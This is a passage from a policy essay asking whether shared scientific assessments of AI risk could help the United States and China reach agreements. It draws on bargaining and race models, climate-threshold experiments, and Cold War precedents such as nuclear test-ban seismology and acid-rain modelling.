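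The second unofficial channel was a meeting in Singapore in April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed which safety research mattered most. They included staff of leading American AI companies and researchers from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) built directly on the first edition of the Safety Report and divided the research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The participants argued that even competitors have reasons to share some of this research, just as rival aircraft manufacturers share safety information.

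The Singapore document probably comes closest to showing that an assessment can give scientists from rival countries a common starting point. But it is a list of questions to study, which are easier to agree on than answers or limits. Bengio and colleagues also list Russell, Yao and Zhang, who take part in the Dialogues, among the Safety Report's senior advisers, so a government should not count a statement from the Dialogues as separate support for the report's findings. The personal trust these scientists have built up may still be useful if their governments ever want to talk seriously.

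### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have talked about AI directly, but neither panel is known to have played a part in those talks. Their first formal talks, in Geneva in May 2024, took place three days before the interim Safety Report appeared. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They could agree on this without a scientific assessment because neither side needed to know how capable the other's models were.

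No US-China government talks in 2026 are known to have used either body's findings. In July, Chinese officials defended distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs, as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). American agencies later accused six Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale. The dispute is over who is copying from whom, and the panels have little evidence of their own on that question. Officials on both sides may have read the reports and used them in private. But an American negotiator who cited the UN Panel would be relying on a body the United States voted against, and the second edition of the Safety Report, unlike the first, has no American government nominee to vouch for it.

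## When does a shared assessment help rivals agree?

Whether the panels' findings could help Washington and Beijing reach an agreement depends on what is preventing one. Political scientists have studied this question mostly for war, where a simple model shows how a shared estimate of the danger can make a deal possible. The same model shows how a report can also make a deal impossible, and which obstacles no report can remove.

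### The range of possible deals

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments go to war. Even the winner loses lives and money, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two players can split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20). Both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Those splits make up the bargaining range, the set of agreements that both sides prefer to no agreement.

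The range can disappear if the players disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much.

Fearon considered three reasons why governments might disagree in this way. Nationalism or some other emotion may bias leaders' estimates. Military analysts in two countries may reach different conclusions from the same facts because the world is complicated. Or one government may know something the other does not. Fearon counted only this last reason as fully rational, since under a strict definition two rational people with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. He found the explanation from complexity entirely plausible, but classed it as "bounded rationality" and concentrated on private information.

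A scientific assessment helps mostly with the complexity that Fearon set aside, because no ministry has read all the published research and reasoned perfectly about it.

### A race with invented numbers

The model can be adapted to a race between two states, A and B, for a prize worth 1. The prize stands for the economic and military advantages of leading in AI. The states can race for it or agree to divide it. A puts its own chance of winning the race at p<sub>A</sub>, while B puts A's chance at p<sub>B</sub>. Each state loses C by racing, whoever wins, measured in the same units as the prize.

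A expects to get p<sub>A</sub> − C from racing, so it will refuse any smaller share. B thinks its own chance of winning is 1 − p<sub>B</sub>, so racing is worth 1 − p<sub>B</sub> − C to B, which will therefore let A have at most p<sub>B</sub> + C. A deal exists only if the least that A will accept is no more than the most that B will give:

p<sub>A</sub> − C ≤ p<sub>B</sub> + C, which is the same as p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub> ≤ 2C.

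All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | p<sub>A</sub> | p<sub>B</sub> | C | Least A accepts | Most B gives A | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | No |
| A report brings the estimates of A's chance closer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Yes |
| A report raises the agreed chance of disaster instead | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.68 | Yes |

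At the start, A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, while B thinks its own chance is 60% and A's is 40%. Their estimates of A's chance differ by 0.3, which is more than twice the cost of racing, so no deal is acceptable to both. In the second row, a report moves each side a third of the way towards the other's view. They can then agree on a deal that gives A a share between 0.50 and 0.60. For example, a report might do this by clarifying how much computing power matters compared with better methods. But each side's estimate also depends on what it knows about its own unreleased models, which a panel cannot see.

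In the third row, A and B remain as overconfident as before, and only their view of the danger changes. Suppose C is 0.08 in ordinary costs plus the chance that racing causes a disaster multiplied by 2, because each state would lose twice what the prize is worth. If both states put the chance at 1%, C is 0.08 + 0.02, or 0.10, and no deal is possible. If a report persuades both that the chance is 10%, C rises to 0.28 and A's share can be anything from 0.42 to 0.68. With these numbers, a deal becomes possible once the agreed chance reaches 3.5%.

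Good news about safety can also end an agreement, even when the news is correct. If a later report convinces both states that the chance is only 1% after all, the range closes again and they go back to racing. This is not always bad, because a safer race does less damage. A panel that hid good news to protect a treaty would soon lose its readers' trust.

The chance in this example is the extra danger that comes from racing. If advanced AI would be just as dangerous under an agreement, both states would face the same expected loss either way, and a report that raised the estimate of the danger would give them no new reason to agree. A panel would therefore have to find more than that AI is dangerous. It would have to find that haste makes AI more dangerous, or that the agreement on offer would make it less so.

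### The less frightened side gets better terms

The two states can reach a deal without agreeing about the danger. Suppose A puts the chance of disaster at 1% and B puts it at 10%, and both keep their original estimates of who would win. The expected loss from racing is then 0.10 for A and 0.28 for B. A will accept no less than 0.60 and B will give up to 0.68, so a deal is possible, but B concedes more because it is more afraid.

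Now suppose both states accept a report's finding that the chance is 5.5%, halfway between their estimates. The loss from racing becomes 0.19 for each, and A's share must lie between 0.51 and 0.59. The range is as wide as before, so a deal is no easier to find. But the range has moved by 0.09 in B's favour, which gives A a reason to dispute the report. The range would have widened if the report had raised A's estimate without lowering B's.

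Governments therefore have a reason to look less afraid of AI than they are. Fearon describes a similar incentive before wars, when a government may exaggerate its willingness to fight to win concessions. A government may dismiss a panel's warnings in public and still believe them, so Trump's public remarks about AI risk in the autumn of 2026 are weak evidence of what American officials privately think.

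### Claims from interested parties

Fearon explains why governments often cannot solve a problem of hidden facts by telling each other what they know. Suppose B can announce how strong it is without giving anything up or taking any risk. B will announce whatever would get it the best terms, whether or not it is true. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement.

Proving a claim can also require revealing secrets. In 1904, Japan's military leaders put their chances against Russia at about even, while Russian leaders were almost certain that Russia would win. Japan could not have convinced them otherwise without explaining how it planned to fight. AI companies face the same trade-off, which Anthropic gave as its reason for redacting METR's assessment.

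A signal is more informative if a bluffing government would be unwilling to send it. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops and making public threats that would embarrass leaders who backed down. In AI, a government might let a rival's scientists test a model, which would be risky if the government had lied about what the model could do.

An outsider asked to pass on the information has motives too. Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) models a mediator who has some information about whether an opponent would fight. A mediator who cares only about preventing war has reason to say that the opponent will fight, even when this is false, because a frightened government demands less. The government knows this and ignores the warning. It can believe a mediator who is somewhat on its side, because that mediator would gladly have said so if a larger demand were safe. If the bias is too strong,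 however, the mediator will encourage large demands whatever the risk.

Kydd gives the example of Viktor Chernomyrdin, the Russian envoy who helped persuade the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to accept NATO's terms in 1999. Russia sympathised with Serbia, so its warning that NATO was preparing to invade was believable. But a credible mediator can also make war more likely. If a government was going to make a large concession anyway, a trusted report that its opponent is weak may lead it to demand more.

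Kydd's model is about an opponent's resolve, but a similar problem arises for scientists who assess the dangers of a technology. If officials in Washington think that Yoshua Bengio's main aim is to prevent a catastrophe, they may expect the same warning from him whatever the evidence. They might take that warning more seriously from an American scientist who wants the United States to win the AI race and would have been pleased to find that moving fast was safe. Officials in Beijing might likewise take it more seriously from a Chinese scientist who wants China to win. This is a better argument for having American and Chinese members on a panel than the usual one about balance, and it favours members whom their own governments regard as sympathetic over members who seem neutral.

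The problem is less severe for a panel than for Kydd's mediator, who offers no proof. A sceptical ministry can look up the studies behind a panel's finding and have its own experts repeat some of the tests. It has to trust the panel mainly on matters of judgement, such as how much weight to give a study, and on evidence nobody else can see.

Kydd later found in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006) that a mediator's wish to keep a reputation for honesty can also make up for indifference or a limited bias. The panels publish at least once a year, so if readers discovered an exaggeration in one report, they would trust the next one less. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues add in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that deception is riskier for democratic mediators, because the media in a democracy are more likely to expose it. Scientists run a similar risk because their colleagues can expose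 them, though not when the evidence is secret.

AI companies are interested parties too. A developer's claim that its own model is safe gives a government little information, because the developer would want people to believe this even if it were false. A developer that admits to a danger deserves more attention, but it may still have a motive to exaggerate. A company that is ahead may want rules that slow its competitors, and Salvaggio has argued that warnings of catastrophe work as advertising. A useful test is whether the company would have made the same statement if the statement were false. OpenAI's disclosures about the Hugging Face breach do fairly well on this test, because they were embarrassing and a second company could have contradicted them.

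### Promises that neither side can make

Two governments with the same information and no secrets from each other may still be unable to agree because of what Fearon calls a commitment problem. No authority above states can enforce their agreements, so a deal that both prefer today may fail because one of them will have a reason to break it later.

Suppose A and B both put A's chance of winning at 0.5, and each would lose 0.10 of the prize's value by racing. Both would accept any split that gives A between 0.40 and 0.60, and they agree to divide the prize equally. But both expect A's chance to rise to 0.8 within a year. A will then refuse any share below 0.70 and want to renegotiate. B expects this, and may prefer to race now, while the odds are still even.

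Fearon argues that a declining state starts a preventive war because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger, not because it expects an attack later. A scientific report cannot solve this problem, because neither side is misinformed. An accurate forecast could even make matters worse by showing the declining state how quickly it was falling behind.

An agreement that keeps the balance from shifting so far might help. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give away some sources of its new strength. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) applies a similar idea to technology. The state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, depending partly on how far apart the rivals are.

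Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object to treating a race for a powerful technology as bargaining over shares, because the winner might gain so much, so suddenly, that nothing would be left to divide. This is a serious objection to a grand bargain over who leads in AI. In practice, it is largely a commitment problem, because the states could agree in advance that the winner would share the benefits, but nobody could make it do so afterwards. The objection has less force against narrower agreements, such as one to hold back a single dangerous line of research, because breaking them would bring a smaller advantage.

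### When knowing more makes a race worse

The bargaining model compares a deal with a race, but assumes the danger of the race is fixed. Other models leave out the deal and describe how states behave during the race. In these models, more information sometimes makes disaster more likely.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a random level of capability, between zero and an upper limit, and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, it gets an amount between 0 and 1 that depends on what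 the paper calls enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

They solved the model for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. They considered three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and everyone knows every team's. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

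| Upper limit of capability | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A higher limit means that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less. In the top two rows, it is more dangerous for the teams to know each other's capability than to know only their own. If each team knows only its own, weaker teams take the most risk, and a weak team can win only if its rival is also weak. If everyone knows both capabilities, the leader cuts safety whenever the other team is close behind, however capable both teams are. But in the bottom row, where skill counts for less and enmity is moderate, sharing the information is safer.

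It is always at least as safe for no team to know anyone's capability, but this has little practical use because each team would have to be ignorant even of its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that teams were close to this ignorant, because AI researchers knew their resources but not how hard the task was. That is a poor description of a company that constantly tests its own models.

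Emery-Xu and colleagues made the model more realistic by adding luck, so the state with the better score is more likely, but not certain, to win. How much a small lead helps depends on what they call the decisiveness of the race. A state that leads by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, about 65% at 6, and about 88% at 20.

In this model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, because cutting corners is unlikely to change the result, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. In the main example, public information about capability is safer than private information when decisiveness is below 6, and less safe above that. Openness therefore tends to help early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work. It becomes more dangerous near the end, when success seems certain and a small lead may settle the race.

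Emery-Xu and colleagues see both effects in the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the United States wrongly believed it was far behind in long-range missiles and rushed to build more. A credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented that rush. The launch of the first Soviet satellite correctly showed the Americans that the race was close, and this made them speed up. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since many other things also influenced American policy.

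Both models make strong assumptions. Each team's capability is fixed from the start, a disaster harms everyone equally, and in the basic versions only the winner's choices affect safety. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices affect safety too, both states took less care. That version is closer to AI, since a country that comes second can still release a dangerous system. More importantly, states cannot make agreements in either model. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information may play a different role when states can make them.

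Everyone in these models also knows exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds, so the harmful information is about who is ahead. The models are therefore a reason for caution about comparing countries, but not an argument against assessing the risks of AI. In the UN Panel's figures, the American lead looks very large in computing power and much smaller in notable models. An official who relied on the computing figures might see no need to hurry, while one who relied on the count of notable models might want to cut back on safety.

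A panel may also affect how decisive governments think the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded talk of rapid and certain progress can raise the risk. Their example, the excitement about language models, no longer looks unfounded, but a correct forecast could have the same effect. If a panel reports that AI's abilities double every few months, governments may conclude that a small lead is worth a large risk. Leaving the figure out would hardly help, because both governments can get it elsewhere. Ministries also need it to plan.

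Even findings about better safeguards may have mixed effects. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes how states can offset a gain in safety by taking more risk, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster.

### How precise a warning needs to be

Experiments can test the modeling assumption that people respond to incentives. The most relevant ones are about climate change and test whether groups can avoid a catastrophe when nobody knows exactly where the danger begins.

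In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions, and another €20 they could not spend on chips. The first ten chips cost each student €0.10 apiece and the next ten cost €1 apiece. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. But if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, everyone lost €15. In some groups, the loss was instead an amount between €10 and €20 that nobody knew in advance. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged how many chips they would buy, but neither was binding.

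In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then varied how precisely the students knew the threshold. Ten groups played each version of the game.

| Threshold, in chips | Loss for each student if the group falls short | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 |
| 145–155 | €15 | 4 of 10 |
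| 140–160 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 |

Groups did no worse when they didn't know the size of the loss, but much worse when they didn't know where the threshold was. When it could be anywhere between 100 and 200, the average group bought fewer than 80 chips. Only four of those 20 groups had any chance of avoiding the loss. Their chances were at most 20%, and all four suffered the loss. The six other groups with a threshold between 145 and 155 did much better, each with at least a 30% chance of avoiding it.

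Trust fell sharply along with cooperation. When the threshold was exactly 150, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When it was somewhere between 100 and 200 and the loss was €15, only 18% did. The two papers report identical figures for both versions, so the 2014 paper probably reuses those groups. It extends the earlier experiment rather than repeating it independently.

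Cooperation collapses when the range is wide because a chip is worth less to its buyer than it costs. If the range is 100 to 200 chips and the group's total is already inside it, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 that every chip pays, the buyer gets €0.20 for €1. The chip is worth €2 to the group, so everyone would like somebody else to buy it. If the range is 145 to 155, one more chip lowers the chance by ten percentage points and is worth €1.55 to the buyer alone. Barrett and Dannenberg calculated that self-interest would support cooperation only if the range was no wider than 15.8 chips, and the students' behaviour changed between ranges 10 and 20 chips wide.

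When the threshold for catastrophe is precise, people hold back because they would suffer if they didn't. Barrett, who set out the theory in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that in this case "nature herself enforces an agreement". If the threshold is vague, somebody has to enforce the agreement.

A vague warning can still sustain cooperation if the threatened loss is large enough. By the same calculation, cooperation could have held with a threshold between 100 and 200 if each student had stood to lose at least €95. Some people think the worst outcome from AI is human extinction. A government that believed this might hold back without knowing exactly where the danger began, but it would have much less reason to if it expected a damaging but survivable accident.

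Warnings usually become more precise over time. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment on the effect of this, with 240 people from an Australian university in groups of six. Each person had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group's total fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

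Nine of the ten groups with a known threshold contributed at least $120, but only three of the ten that stayed uncertain did. Four groups reached that amount with the vaguer warning and seven with the more precise one. People gave significantly more after the precise warning, but the rise from three groups to seven was not statistically significant because there were so few groups. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning gave the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

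These experiments are weak evidence about how states would behave. The players were students with a few euros at stake, and they didn't answer to voters or generals. Everyone in a group had equal resources, and nobody gained power when another player lost money, whereas a state may welcome a rival's loss. The students also had no reason to doubt the range, because the experimenters chose it and announced it to everyone, but governments would have to rely on a panel they might not trust. The success rates are therefore almost no guide to the chances of an AI agreement. States may still share the students' incentive to leave the sacrifices to others when their own contribution makes little difference to the danger.

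The panels' findings on that point are far less precise than the information that helped the students. No one knows how capable an AI system would have to be before people could no longer control it, or whether there is a single threshold. The UN Panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. A better report could narrow the uncertainty considerably and still leave it too wide to change what governments do. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement in such cases, such as trade restrictions on countries that stay outside a treaty. For AI, governments would also need a way to check whether treaty members were complying.

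## What did earlier scientific bodies establish between rival states?

Governments that want to check each other's compliance must first agree on what their instruments can detect. American and Soviet scientists tried to settle that question for nuclear tests. Their assessment fed more directly into talks between the superpowers than the ones Cold War opponents shared on radioactive fallout and acid rain, but it also broke down faster.

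### Fallout and the UN's radiation committee

In 1954, radioactive debris, or fallout, from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific drifted onto a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Many biologists and physicians warned that atmospheric tests were creating a genetic hazard around the world. In December 1955, the General Assembly set up the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) to assess how much radiation people were receiving and how it affected them. Fifteen governments, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Japan, each appointed a scientist. The committee took no measurements of its own and relied on what governments and researchers reported.

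Higuchi's *Political Fallout* describes how the United States and Britain sponsored a purely technical committee to keep fallout separate from demands for a test ban. The two countries had the most research to contribute, and they used it to steer the committee towards a reassuring conclusion. Japanese scientists challenged them after highly contaminated rice was found in Japan. Soviet physicists and geneticists also challenged them, which suited the Kremlin's campaign for a test ban. The geneticists had a motive of their own as well, since evidence of genetic damage helped them fight Lysenkoism, the officially favoured Soviet doctrine that rejected genetics.

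The committee adopted its first report unanimously in June 1958 and produced a second in 1962. Its members accepted that even small doses of radiation could cause genetic damage, but could not settle whether there was a safe dose for cancer. In June 1956, separate American and British committees had reached similarly reassuring conclusions about genetic damage, but they too had disagreed strongly about the cancer risk from strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout. Campaigners in both countries used the disagreement to argue for stopping the tests as a precaution.

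The nuclear powers stopped testing in November 1958. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States soon followed, but in 1963 they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. According to the UN Information Service (2006), UNSCEAR's first two reports "laid the scientific grounds" for the treaty.

Historians give the committee less credit than that. Most have treated the treaty as a step in arms control, and Holloway, Dorsey and colleagues (2024), in *Roundtable on Toshihiro Higuchi*, consider it wholly new to read the treaty as a response to fallout. Higuchi thinks the changed understanding of fallout did influence the nuclear powers, but the committee was only one source of that change. Citizens' groups in the United States and Britain had also tested food and found unusually contaminated wheat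 and milk, which forced officials to admit how little science supported their assurances.

The sceptics argue that governments signed because the treaty had come to require little sacrifice. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* points out that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, accepted a ban on atmospheric tests once Soviet scientists could improve their weapons by testing underground. Higuchi also counts underground testing among the causes, and the two explanations fit together fairly well. Fear of fallout gave governments a reason to stop testing in the atmosphere, and underground testing let them do so without giving up much. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. But the ban on atmospheric tests has lasted. Even France and China, which refused to sign, eventually stopped, and China carried out the last atmospheric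 test in 1980.

### A detection network for nuclear tests

In 1958 the superpowers put a narrower question to scientists. If they banned nuclear tests, could they detect a violation?

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed from the start about the purpose of technical talks on a nuclear test ban. President Eisenhower wanted to know whether a ban was enforceable before he agreed to one. Khrushchev at first refused technical talks, saying a test ban was a political matter. When Eisenhower wrote that such studies were "necessary preliminaries" to putting political decisions into effect, the Soviets took this to mean that a treaty was sure to follow, according to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*.

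The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a joint delegation, and the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent one each. The experts agreed fairly easily about explosions in the air and the oceans, which can be detected from sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. Underground explosions were much harder to agree about, because a deep one can be detected only from the shaking of the ground, which may look like an earthquake. The experts had seismic data from just one underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT).

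The experts relied on one method for telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. The experts wanted a clear reading of this first movement from at least five stations, so the number of stations determined how small an explosion they could identify.

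The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 posts to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. William Penney, who led the British scientists, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts and ten ships, which would identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Both sides accepted it. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the 20 to 100 events a year that would remain suspicious.

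In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA, Scoville counted three major Soviet concessions. The Soviets agreed to let foreign observers join flights over their territory to collect debris, to accept 15 to 20 control posts, each with at least 30 people, and, in principle, to allow inspections. They also pressed for a network sensitive enough to catch explosions of one kiloton. Scoville concluded that the Soviets did not intend to test in secret. In Fearon's terms, asking for such a network was an informative signal, because a government planning to cheat would not have wanted one.

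But the experts left open who would order an inspection. The West wanted inspectors to visit after every suspicious event, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

### New data and a split by nationality

Treaty negotiations opened on 31 October 1958, but the agreement about the science lasted little more than two months longer. That October the United States had carried out a test series called Hardtack II, which included several underground explosions. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the tests had shown the Geneva network would identify 90% of events only from about 20 kilotons upwards, instead of five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions.

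James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, called the new data considerably more reliable than Rainier's, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. But there was still very little of it, and an American panel that studied how to improve the network warned that its estimates had "all the limitations of that small sample", according to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*.

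The Soviets refused for months to consider the American data. When they sent their seismologists back to Geneva in November 1959, the two delegations fitted different formulas for seismic magnitude to the same explosions. With Y as the yield in kilotons, the American formula was 3.65 + log Y and the Soviet formula was 4.2 + ⅔ log Y.

| | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion | 3.65 | 4.20 |
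| Magnitude of a 5-kiloton explosion | 4.35 | 4.67 |
| Magnitude of a 20-kiloton explosion | 4.95 | 5.07 |
| Earthquakes a year stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The two formulas nearly agree about large explosions and differ most for small ones. The difference mattered more for small explosions because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, and a small explosion can be mistaken for one. The 1958 conference had put the number of such earthquakes at 10,000, so each side had moved away from the agreed figure in the direction that suited its government.

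*Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) shows how American and Soviet scientists calculated different magnitudes for the same explosions. Seismic waves arrive weakly at stations between about 1,000 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion. The Soviets left out the readings from this zone as unreliable, which raised the average magnitude, while the Americans kept them. For the largest explosion, the Americans calculated an average of 4.8 and the Soviets 5.1. The Soviets also objected that the American seismograph did not exactly match the one specified in 1958, although no existing instrument did.

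The Americans had also brought a theory that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, which might weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban, and Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of one, both argued for the theory. The Soviets asked whether Latter had come to Geneva to help end testing or to block a ban. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviets later conceded that the theory was valid on paper but saw no proof that anyone could make it work.

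Every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether to ban tests. Barth found no evidence in the official records that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments, and the American scientists had no instructions to emphasise disagreement. With so few explosions to study, competent people could defend either reading of the data in good faith. The two sides could not agree on conclusions about the disputed data, so they attached separate statements to a report of the proceedings.

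### Who turned out to be right

The Soviets were closer to the truth about whether a ban was enforceable. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales write that seismologists knew by the early 1970s that the real number was approximately zero. Neither side was right about the magnitude of a small explosion. A 1981 formula for the Nevada test site gives 3.92 for one kiloton, almost exactly halfway between the two delegations' figures.

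The Soviets were also partly lucky. The first movement of the ground, which everyone had relied on in 1958, proved very unreliable because background noise often hides it. Seismologists later found a better method, which compares waves that travel along the Earth's surface with waves that travel through its interior. If an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the interior, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large. This method was not ready in time for the negotiators of 1958 to 1963.

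The negotiators had to base their rules on methods that did not work well. In 1960 the Soviets proposed exempting any event deeper than 60 kilometres from inspection, since nobody could drill that far. The next year the United States exploded a bomb about 350 metres down in a New Mexico salt formation. Seismic data placed it at a depth of about 130 kilometres, so the Soviet rule would have exempted it from inspection as an earthquake.

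The science brought the two sides somewhat closer. By 1962 American researchers had found that the Soviet Union had far fewer shallow earthquakes than they had thought, and the United States reduced its demand from about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory to between eight and ten. Khrushchev offered two or three. The two sides never closed this gap. Seismology was no longer the main obstacle, since the Soviets saw inspections as cover for spying and many in Congress would not accept a treaty without them. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

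### Seismologists who kept exchanging data

Seismologists from both blocs tried again in 1976, when what is now the UN's Conference on Disarmament set up a Group of Scientific Experts. Governments nominated its members and asked them how countries could work together to detect and identify seismic events. Governments did not ask them whether a test ban was a good idea or how much uncertainty a government should accept.

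Unlike the experts of 1958, the group could test its own proposals. In its first technical test, in 1984, stations in many countries exchanged measurements that seismologists had read off their records. In the second, in 1991, they also exchanged the recordings themselves. In its report to the Conference on Disarmament that year, the group thanked the World Meteorological Organization, whose telecommunications network, built for weather data, could also carry seismic data. Seven countries outside the conference, including Norway and Switzerland, sent experts to the session.

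The third test began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995, a year after governments had started negotiating a comprehensive ban, and sixty countries took part. *GSETT 3*, written while the group was still planning the test, calls for an "operationally realistic" trial of collecting, distributing and processing data quickly. In 1996 the group told the Conference on Disarmament that the experimental system could keep running while the treaty's own monitoring system took over, so there would be no gap in the data.

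The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature that September. According to the National Academies, its text is about 50 times as long as that of the 1963 treaty, largely because of its verification rules. Ringdal (1996) considered seismic monitoring the best developed of the treaty's four detection technologies and gave much of the credit to the group. Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, describes the group's work as the conceptual development of the treaty's verification system. Both are seismologists judging their own field, but it is easy to trace how the trials led to the final system. The CTBTO, which runs the system, started work in March 1997 with nine people and later had about 300 monitoring facilities.

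The group deserves much less credit for the decision to ban tests. It worked for 18 years before the negotiations of 1994, and for most of that time no treaty was in sight. Richards and Zavales think that by the late 1960s seismologists could already monitor a ban to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, which would mean the technical obstacle disappeared more than 25 years before governments agreed to a ban.

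### A computer model of acid rain

The fourth assessment concerned air pollution, not weapons. Wind carried sulphur from power stations across Europe over borders, including the one between East and West, and it fell as acid rain on lakes and forests. In 1979 eastern and western governments signed a convention on air pollution. It had a joint monitoring programme, with stations in many countries and modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow.

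The superpowers and other governments founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna. From late 1983, its researchers built a computer model called RAINS. An early IIASA report explains that a user enters a pattern of energy use, and the model estimates how much sulphur will fall in each area, what harm it will do and how much it would cost to prevent. Given an environmental goal, the model can also identify the best places to cut emissions.

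Negotiators set the goal using critical loads. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines a critical load as the highest yearly amount of pollution at which long-term harm to an ecosystem is unlikely. This amount varies greatly from place to place, because some soils can neutralise more acid than others. Negotiators used maps of critical loads to see which areas needed the most protection, and measurements and models to see where the pollution there came from.

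This made it possible to replace the flat-rate cuts that Schopp describes in earlier agreements. Suppose two countries send sulphur to the same forest, and protecting it requires a cut of 60 tonnes. Removing a tonne costs €100 in one country and €300 in the other. If each removes 30 tonnes, the total cost is €12,000. If the first country removes all 60, the forest gets the same protection for €6,000, but that country pays the whole amount. A model can be used to find the cheaper plan, but the countries still have to decide whether the second should share the cost.

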